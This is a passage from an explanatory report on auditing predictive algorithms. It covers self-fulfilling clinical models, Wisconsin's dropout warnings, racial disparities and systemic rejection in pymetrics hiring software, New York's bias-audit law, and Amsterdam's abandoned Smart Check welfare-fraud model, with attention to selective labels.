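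The method assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, and that predictions do not affect the label. These assumptions can be reasonable for a model that diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray, but both fail at the cancer centre, where predicting that a patient will die helps to cause the death.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by building a model that estimates each patient's risk with and without treatment. This requires either large trials or records of why doctors treated some patients and not others, and the model may be less accurate. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) points out that ordinary models often associate blood pressure drugs with higher risk, although the drugs reduce it. One likely reason is that people take them because they already have high blood pressure. Correcting the model to reflect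 the drugs' real effect makes it worse at predicting who will fall ill under current care, so a developer choosing by AUC would pick the uncorrected model, which is wrong about treatment.

### Accurate dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Outside medicine, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023 to estimate each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time. The system used more than 40 facts about the student, school and district, and labelled each student as low, moderate or high risk. Schools were supposed to help the high-risk students first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with data on about 215,000 students.

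The system ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Students with an estimated chance of graduating just below about 75.5% got the high-risk label, and those just above it got the moderate-risk label. These two groups should be nearly identical on average, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off can be attributed to the label.

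Among 1,888 students near the cut-off for high risk, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Being labeled moderate rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have helped a good deal or not at all. The analysis included only districts that logged in to the system at least once a year, so districts that ignored it cannot explain the weak result. The estimates apply to students near the cut-offs and might differ for those at the greatest risk.

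The usual metrics could not have settled the question. An earlier study had estimated the system's AUC at 0.86, compared with 0.80 later, but the two figures describe different cohorts, and many schools already helped struggling students before the system was introduced. If schools had given no help before and then helped high-risk students, the fall in AUC would suggest benefit under the theorem.

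Calibration is also a poor guide. The scores understated students' chances of graduating by far more than successful help could explain. White students with scores of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time. Non-White students with the same graduation rate had scores of about 60%, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have helped White students before non-White students who were equally likely to drop out.

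Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether schools needed scores for individual students. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about schools and districts. They then compared the 11% of students whom each model rated most at risk, the same share that the state labelled high-risk. The graduation rate was 61% among the students the full model chose and 68% among those the simpler model chose. If extra help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 points in either group, using either model leads to the same number of additional graduates. The argument assumes that the help works equally well in both groups, and the simpler model overlooks struggling students in good schools.

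The state did not systematically record how schools responded to the scores, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Researchers therefore cannot tell whether the extra help was ineffective or students never received it.

Two earlier trials of similar systems assigned schools at random. The first, run by the US Department of Education in 2014, covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students. After a year, the schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grades. The second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to follow most students to graduation. In Wisconsin and in both trials, the evidence suggests a small benefit or none, and does not show that the warnings harmed students.

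### How often this happens

The theorem proves that a model can harm patients while its AUC rises, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Van Amsterdam and colleagues ran simulations without patient data. They found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC increased by more than 0.1. Because the researchers chose the range of settings, the share of harmful cases in the simulations is not evidence of how common such models are in real hospitals.

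The problem may be limited. The radiotherapy case depends on doctors withholding an effective treatment from the patients with the worst prognosis, whereas many models direct extra care to those patients. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at Edinburgh, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* that models of this kind were "not that widely used" in the UK's National Health Service. He considered the problem less acute for diagnostic tools, which are more common there.

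Doctors sometimes withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis. Some prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment. Doctors also often stop resuscitation when they judge it futile, so survival records reflect their judgement as well as the patient's condition. *Validation and comparison of two prearrest prediction scores*, a study of scores that predict survival after in-hospital cardiac arrest, warns that models trained on such records may reinforce those judgements.

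*Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically ill Adults with Acute Ischemic Stroke* declines to recommend any single clinical variable for predicting whether a patient with severe stroke would die despite full life support, judging that self-fulfilling prophecies had made the risk of bias in the existing studies too high. *When Predictions Shape Reality* reports that researchers have also observed self-fulfilling prophecies in resuscitation decisions. This evidence makes the mechanism credible, but it mostly concerns doctors' own expectations and does not measure how many deaths a deployed model has caused.

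Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) write in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that fairness researchers have paid little attention to predictions that shape outcomes. Even a live test may not show whether a model helps patients. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a hospital pilot that did not demonstrate any clinical value from a model that predicted death after surgery. The original model had a high AUC, but staff seldom acted on its warnings, partly because they often had no clear way to change a high-risk patient's outcome.

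## Hiring software that looks fair on average but not job by job

In the medical cases, finding the harm took evidence from outside the usual records, such as a comparison hospital or a trial. A vendor of hiring software may already hold the records that reveal a problem but miss it by pooling all its clients' jobs before checking. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Software from one vendor, pymetrics, scored every application. In the pooled data, it recommended Black applicants nearly as often as White applicants. But about a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the software recommended Black applicants far less often than the group it recommended most.

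### From games to recommendations

Pymetrics screens applicants with online games instead of CVs. Its clients, many of them large companies, send applicants to its website to play 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and risk tolerance. One game measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons, according to *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026), an interview with the researchers.

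For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job at that company from those of random people in the pymetrics database. The model turns a new applicant's game results into a score between 0 and 1, and the software recommends applicants who score above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. Employers make the final decision, but the average position attracted 2,404 applications, so recruiters were unlikely to consider people the software had not recommended.

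The label is therefore whether a player already works in the role, which is a proxy for whether an applicant would do the job well. A model can predict this label accurately while favouring the kind of person the company has hired before. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they could not test whether the models picked good employees.

The models do not use names, race or gender, and pymetrics tries to remove group differences from each model it produces. The company funded an earlier audit, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, and employed four of its eight authors. The audit inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid such differences.

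### The four-fifths rule and the pooled figures

The 0.8 warning level for impact ratios comes from the four-fifths rule. US federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group, whatever the employer intended. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it does not make a procedure illegal. An employer may be able to defend the procedure if no less discriminatory one would serve the same business need.

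With few applicants, as Ferrara warned, a fixed threshold can raise false alarms. If the software recommends 5 of 10 White applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.6, but two different decisions would have closed the gap. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also required the gap to be statistically significant, using the formula

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the other group, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined. If the software treated both groups alike, chance would produce a z of at least 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time. For the 20 applicants in the example, z is only 0.9.

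The pooled figures for all positions raise no alarm under the four-fifths rule:

| Group | Share recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 |

With so many applications, the gap between Black and White applicants is much too large to be due to chance, but the ratio of 0.90 is above the 0.8 threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a pooled analysis that also found no group below 0.8.

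### How two unfair jobs can average out

Federal guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, and an example shows why. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of two jobs. The software recommends 70% of Black applicants for the first job and 30% for the second, but 50% of White applicants for each.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower impact ratio |
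|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 (White) |
| Second job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 (Black) |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and the gap in each is significant (z = 2.9), but the two jobs combined appear perfectly fair. If the first job is in a warehouse and the second in finance, the average hides that the software is steering Black applicants away from finance. The warehouse's higher selection rate does not help a Black applicant for the finance job.

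### The results for each position

When researchers test hundreds of positions, some will fail by chance even if the software treats everyone alike. Bommasani and colleagues allowed for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold for flagging a position so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions should be false alarms. The 5% limit is approximate because the comparison group for each position is whichever group did best. The table shows how many positions had adverse impact against each group.

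| Group | Positions with enough data | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications going to those positions (after correction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.82% |

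The uncorrected figures also matter, because a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer whose numbers look bad. The last column counts applications, but the share of people affected is higher, as 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, mistakenly gives the 26% as a share of applicants.

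Jobs that favour opposite groups, as in the example, probably explain only a small part of the result, since just four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants. Dilution by the positions that passed seems to matter more. If the 82 positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. Spread over all applications from Black applicants, including those to positions that passed, the shortfall is only 7.4 points, which passes the four-fifths rule when the top rate is 58.3%. By the same measure, Asian applicants missed out on another 29,320 recommendations in the flagged positions.

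Even an average within one type of occupation can hide adverse impact in individual positions. When the researchers grouped positions by type of occupation, the average impact ratio fell below 0.8 only for Black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average for Black applicants was 0.81, but 8 of the 48 positions had adverse impact against them.

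Comparing only men with women would have revealed little, since after correction 17 positions had adverse impact against women and one against men. When the researchers divided applicants by race and gender together, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. That figure is high partly because comparing more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate, which lowers every other group's ratio.

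Testing each position separately can miss bias, because many positions attract too few applicants from a given group. Suppose a position has 20 Black and 80 White applicants, and the software recommends 45% and 60% of them. The impact ratio is 0.75, but z is only 1.2, so the test does not flag the position. Of the 1,746 positions, 974 had too little data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants. A good pooled figure does not prove that each job is fair, but pooling can reveal a modest bias spread across many small positions, so an auditor has reason to calculate both figures.

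Jurafsky, one of the researchers, said in Stanford Report's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) that the cause of the disparities is unknown. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. Someone living close to poverty, for example, may approach risk differently from someone who has never gone hungry. The training data could also contribute, because each model learns from a company's existing staff, who may not be very diverse.

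The company tried to remove bias from its models, which makes the results more puzzling. Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that courts use statistical tests to judge whether a practice has already put a group at a disadvantage, whereas developers use them as targets when building a model. A model that meets the target for one set of people may miss it for the people who apply. That could explain how pymetrics models passed checks during training and failed in use, but Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company developed its models and did not test this explanation.

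### Rejection by every employer

The same data revealed a harm that impact ratios don't measure. Applicants usually try several employers, hoping one will see something the others missed. If the employers all buy their software from one vendor, an applicant's chances at each may not be independent.

Suppose two employers each recommend 50 of the same 100 applicants. About 25 people will be rejected by both if the employers' decisions are unrelated, but 50 will be if they use the same model. In both cases, each employer has recommended 50 applicants and rejected 50, and the impact ratios are the same. Only data that track the same person across employers can reveal the difference. The pymetrics data allowed this because each applicant had a single identification number.

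Bommasani and colleagues call failure at every position a person applied to "systemic rejection". It happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. On average, the software declined to recommend 41.8% of applications. If decisions were independent and all had that rejection rate, about 3% of people would fail at all four positions and about 0.02% at all ten. The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on each position's rejection rate, and found significantly more systemic rejection than it predicted for every number of applications they examined.

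The group at greatest risk was small. About 84% of applicants applied to only one position, and just 522 applied to exactly ten, so the 4% is about 21 people. But 35,712 people applied to exactly four, and about 3,600 of them received no recommendation.

The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company, but few people applied to two employers with the same model. Most repeated rejections came from different models that reached similar results. Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so if a person plays badly once, every client they apply to in that period will run its model on the same results. Two clients would see the same score only if they also share a model, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, writes that two companies using pymetrics would see the same score.

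It is harder to show how much of the excess comes from relying on one vendor. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. There, the rate at which applicants were rejected by every employer they applied to closely matched the rate expected if employers decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in their own data may therefore be a feature of centralised software.

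The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing apart from characteristics such as race and gender, which gave employers little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who assessed them separately would reject some of the same people. The pymetrics data contain no independent measure of ability, so they cannot separate this agreement from agreement caused by the shared vendor. They do show that people who applied to several employers had fewer real chances than the number of applications they sent.

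### Running applicants through every model

An applicant who failed everywhere might have succeeded by applying for different jobs. Researchers normally cannot test this, because nobody knows how an employer would have treated someone who never applied. But a pymetrics model always gives the same score for the same game results, so the company can calculate what any of its models would have recommended.

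The researchers chose 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with all 495 applicable models. Only 939 people received results because the company's systems had changed. Each of them got recommendations from at least 52 models, or about 11% of the total.

No one applies to hundreds of jobs in different countries and industries, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. They started with the models that had actually assessed each person, then added any model that shared at least one applicant with those. For example, if a person had applied for an analyst job and another applicant for that job had also applied to a bank, the simulation could add the bank's model to that person's search. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145.

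The researchers then drew models at random from each person's list. People needed 25 applications before fewer than 0.1% of them were rejected every time, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Passing a model's screening meant only that a recruiter might consider the applicant. The simulation suggests that most repeated rejection is avoidable in principle, but that avoiding it would take a much longer job search.

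### The data agreement and its limits

Pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily, under an agreement that gave it no power to veto the findings. Pymetrics could review a draft for 30 days and remove only its own confidential information. If the draft contained negative findings, the company could start fixing the problems and have those efforts described in the publication.

The agreement still left the researchers dependent on the company. Either side could end it with 30 days' notice, after which the researchers would have had to stop using the data. Their access expired on 31 December 2025. They could not share the data, so another team that wanted to check the results would need its own agreement. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they ask legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

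About 60% of applicants had no race on record, because some declined to give it and some employers did not let pymetrics ask. The researchers had no names to estimate race from, so they excluded these applicants. They expect their figures to understate the number of people affected, because some positions with adverse impact had too little data to test. But the impact ratio for a particular position could be too high or too low if applicants who gave their race fared differently from those who did not.

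The data also end at the tool's recommendation, so they do not show whom employers interviewed or hired. Recruiters could have reduced or worsened the disparities. Bana advises employers to let a random group of applicants past the tool and see how they do, to learn whether it is rejecting good candidates. That would also address the problem of selective labels.

The applications date from December 2018 to December 2022 and come from one vendor, pymetrics, whose games differ greatly from software that reads CVs. Many applicants lived outside the United States, so US employment law may not apply to every position. The results are therefore strong evidence about how pymetrics software behaved in those years, but weaker evidence about hiring tools in 2026.

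Harver bought pymetrics in August 2022. In the announcement, Harver's chief executive called pymetrics "the leader in unbiased soft skills assessments". Harver did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment, and Marketplace's *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds* (2026) reports that the programme could not reach pymetrics.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires audits of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result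 and keep using the tool.

Bommasani and colleagues criticise the city's guidance for encouraging auditors to pool data. In the guidance's example, a vendor gives an auditor records from several employers, and the sample calculation appears to combine them across employers and positions. An auditor who follows the guidance could therefore miss the adverse impact in all 82 positions. The researchers recommend calculating impact ratios separately for each position.

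Published audits seldom contain enough detail for anyone else to do this. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and analysing 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. In 62% of them, they could not tell which job the employer used the tool for. An employer can rely on an audit that contains none of its own data, and several companies appeared to have published results from the same underlying analysis.

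Even with pooling, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Among audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all those applicants belonged to the group in question. Gerchick and colleagues consider that extreme case unlikely. When they assumed instead that those applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure was 28%.

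Employers also have considerable freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. If recruiters consider a score but give it no more weight than any other factor, the tool may fall outside the legal definition. An employer that hasn't published an audit has therefore not necessarily broken the law.

Enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's system "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations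 among the same companies. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

Waiting for complaints is a particularly poor way to detect this kind of harm, because a rejected applicant knows only their own result and cannot calculate the job's impact ratio or compare it with a pooled average.

The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published by a firm that conducts bias audits. The department promised to route complaints properly, review audits more closely and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, citing limited resources. It also said it had no evidence of widespread violations, but its searches had been too limited to produce much evidence. In August 2026, Cunningham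 and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* still described enforcement as quiet and warned employers that it could tighten if the department carried out the recommendations.

Some newer state laws differ from New York's approach. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not they commissioned an audit. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, relies on notices to applicants and does not require audits, though courts may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias.

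Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, is suing the software company Workday, claiming that its tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 positions with different employers. Dunham reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) that the judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law, because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. Mobley can connect his own rejections across companies, but he would need records held by Workday and its clients to show how the software treats other applicants.

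## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model in tests and in live use

Pymetrics tried to remove group differences from its hiring models during training, but differences appeared when real people applied for jobs. Something similar happened with Smart Check, an algorithm Amsterdam built to flag welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model for bias, corrected it and tested it again with good results. When the city used it on live applications in 2023, it was biased against different groups, and the city abandoned the project.

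### The model and its purpose

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can pass it to the investigations department. Investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser quoted in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article comes from a joint investigation by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

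The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Officials knew of the national scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud and wanted to show that a city could use such a system fairly.

The model calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate contribution for each input and adds the contributions up, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. A score above 0.56 marked the application as "investigation-worthy".

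The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these records were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the label depended on subjective judgement. An explainable model lets staff see how an input affects the score, but not whether investigators labelled the past cases correctly.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

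The city had to decide what it meant to treat groups equally. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four measures of equal treatment, using the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate: share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
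| False positive share: wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: share of people not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The false discovery rate was worse for Dutch applicants, and the other three measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

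The chosen measure, the false positive share, understated the gap among people who had done nothing to warrant an investigation. Non-Dutch applicants in this group were 70% more likely than Dutch ones to be flagged. The gap in the false positive share was only 29%, because that measure divides by all applicants of each background, including those labeled investigation-worthy. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data had that label, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. People with the label cannot be false positives, so a group with a higher proportion of them has a lower false positive share at any given false positive rate.

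### The first bias and its correction

The city tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

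The team ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite bias to the model's. They were more likely to investigate women and Dutch nationals needlessly.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data, giving some records more influence than others. Among records labelled investigation-worthy, it increased the weight of Western nationals and reduced that of non-Western nationals. It did the reverse among the remaining records. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, so inputs correlated with nationality became less useful for predicting the label.

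After reweighting, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationals were almost equal. Internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The reweighting targeted only nationality. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, full-time parents were already more likely to be flagged than others, and reweighting widened that gap. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it writes that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another.

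### The live pilot

The pilot lasted a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The city had hoped the model would reduce investigations, but it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was correct about as often. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The reporters also found that applicants with children were wrongly flagged at a higher rate.

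Accounts of the pilot differ on whether it properly compared the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could not compare the two. Accounts of the results also conflict. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The journalists reported that the model flagged more people and was right equally often, which would mean more false positives, so the two accounts cannot both be correct. The journalists' account is better documented because they obtained the pilot's confusion matrices.

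In its evaluation, the city called the bias analysis inconclusive, which is plausible given the pilot's size. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from slightly below zero to about 7 percentage points, so chance could explain the observed gap, but the true gap could also be much larger.

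The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training records were cases worth investigating, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have differed from those in the earlier test, the reweighting may have overcorrected, or the apparent change may be partly noise.

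Some of the team wanted another year to refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 because the city could not be sure it could prevent unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

### How selective labels hide unequal checking

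The city knew outcomes only for people it had investigated. This is the problem of selective labels, and no choice of fairness measure solves it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with describing the problem, using bail decisions as the main example. A court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have returned for trial.

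*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem as

Y = Z × Y*

where Y* is the true outcome, Z is 1 if someone observed it and 0 if not, and Y is what appears in the data. For welfare applications, Y* could be 1 if an application contains a serious error. A zero in the data then has two possible meanings: either an investigator found nothing, or nobody looked.

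Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom made serious errors. Investigators check 400 randomly chosen people in A and 100 in B, and find about 40 errors in A and 10 in B. If the database counts everyone else as error-free, the recorded error rate is 4% in A and 1% in B, although the true rate is 10% in both.

A model that gives everyone in A a risk of 4% and everyone in B a risk of 1% is perfectly calibrated against this database in each group. Its AUC is 0.65 on the recorded outcomes but only 0.5 on the true outcomes. An auditor could calculate every metric separately for A and B without discovering this, because the undetected errors are missing from the test data too.

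Amsterdam trained Smart Check only on people it had investigated, so it did not count uninvestigated people as error-free. This would have worked with random checks, since investigators in the example found errors in 10% of the people they checked in each group. But investigators usually choose people for a reason, which the data may not include.

Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 applicants in each group seem evasive when a caseworker talks to them, and that 40 of these have errors, compared with 60 of the other 900. Investigators check all the applicants who seem evasive in both groups, but in group A they also check 300 of the others.

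| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with errors | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Applicants checked | 400 | 100 |
| Errors found | 60 | 40 |
| Errors found, as a share of all applicants | 6% | 4% |
| Errors found, as a share of those checked | 15% | 40% |

Investigators still treat group A more harshly. A model trained on all applicants would rate A riskier, but one trained only on those checked would rate B much riskier. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) calls the second result "bias reversal" and proves when it happens, using police searches as its example.

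In their model, police search a white pedestrian if the chance of finding contraband seems to be at least c, and a Black pedestrian if it seems to be at least c − τ. The larger τ is, the more biased the police are. Officers notice things that the records omit, so the people they search tend to be riskier than others with the same recorded characteristics. An algorithm trained on these searches therefore overestimates risk. As τ rises, police search more low-risk Black pedestrians, which reduces the overestimate for that group. The algorithm's predicted risk for Black pedestrians falls or stays the same, while its predictions for white pedestrians do not change.

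The reversal depends on accurate labels. It also disappears if the algorithm learns to predict whom officers search instead of what they find.

Smart Check's first results fit this pattern. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the model trained on past investigations was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants. But investigators may also have judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, or the groups may actually have made errors at different rates. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using only records of people whom someone chose to investigate.

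Selective labels also determine which fairness tests an auditor can trust. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that comparing how often a system selects each group requires no outcome labels. The false positive share and the false discovery rate require labels only for flagged people, whom the city's experts re-examined. The false positive and false negative rates also require labels for people the model did not flag. In Smart Check's figures, a "true negative" meant that caseworkers agreed there was no need to investigate, not that anyone had confirmed the application was correct.

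### What random checks would reveal and what they cost

When applicants are checked at random, investigators' suspicions don't affect whose errors end up in the data. If investigators in the example checked 100 random people in each group, they would find about 10 errors in each, whatever earlier investigators had believed about group A.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes a yearly programme in which the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 tax returns, chosen at random within categories such as income. Auditors go through each return almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax people underpay and to train one of the models that select returns for ordinary audits. It does not train that model on the ordinary audits, so the model does not learn from returns that were picked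 because they already looked suspicious.

The researchers used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing which tax returns to audit. When the agency always picked the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, its estimates for the whole population were substantially biased. Adding even a few random audits greatly reduced the bias but was not guaranteed to eliminate it.

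One proposed compromise gives riskier returns a higher chance of selection but gives every return some known chance. The agency weights each result by the inverse of that chance, so a return with a 1-in-50 chance counts as 50 returns. This weighting removes the bias, but the estimates vary more from sample to sample. In the simulations, the compromise raised about as much revenue as other methods.

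Random checks burden people who have done nothing wrong. Critics of the IRS programme object to this burden on compliant taxpayers, and a welfare investigation can be more intrusive than a tax audit. A council representing Amsterdam's benefit recipients said that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, investigating 1,000 applicants at random would mean scrutinising the finances, and perhaps the homes, of about 970 honest people.

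Comparing groups would require many more checks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between fraud rates of 3% and 4%, the city would have to check about 5,300 people in each group. Amsterdam had around 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024. A smaller sample could still reveal large differences, and the city could limit the harm from these checks by reviewing documents without visiting homes or penalising anyone. Its experts had already re-examined flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. Doing the same for a random sample of unflagged applications would have let the city estimate what the model missed.

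### What the public records request revealed

Outsiders know this much about Smart Check because Amsterdam immediately released documents and code when Lighthouse Reports filed a public records request in January 2023, and later released several versions of the model. In other investigations, the newsroom had fought for more than a year to get similar material. Rotterdam, by contrast, told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

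White-box access let the reporters invent an applicant and see how each answer changed the score. They also had much of the outside-the-box material, but they could not yet tell how the model had treated real people, because data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual applicants' records. The two sides therefore agreed that the reporters would write the tests, and city staff would run them on the real data and send back totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement that Lighthouse Reports knows of.

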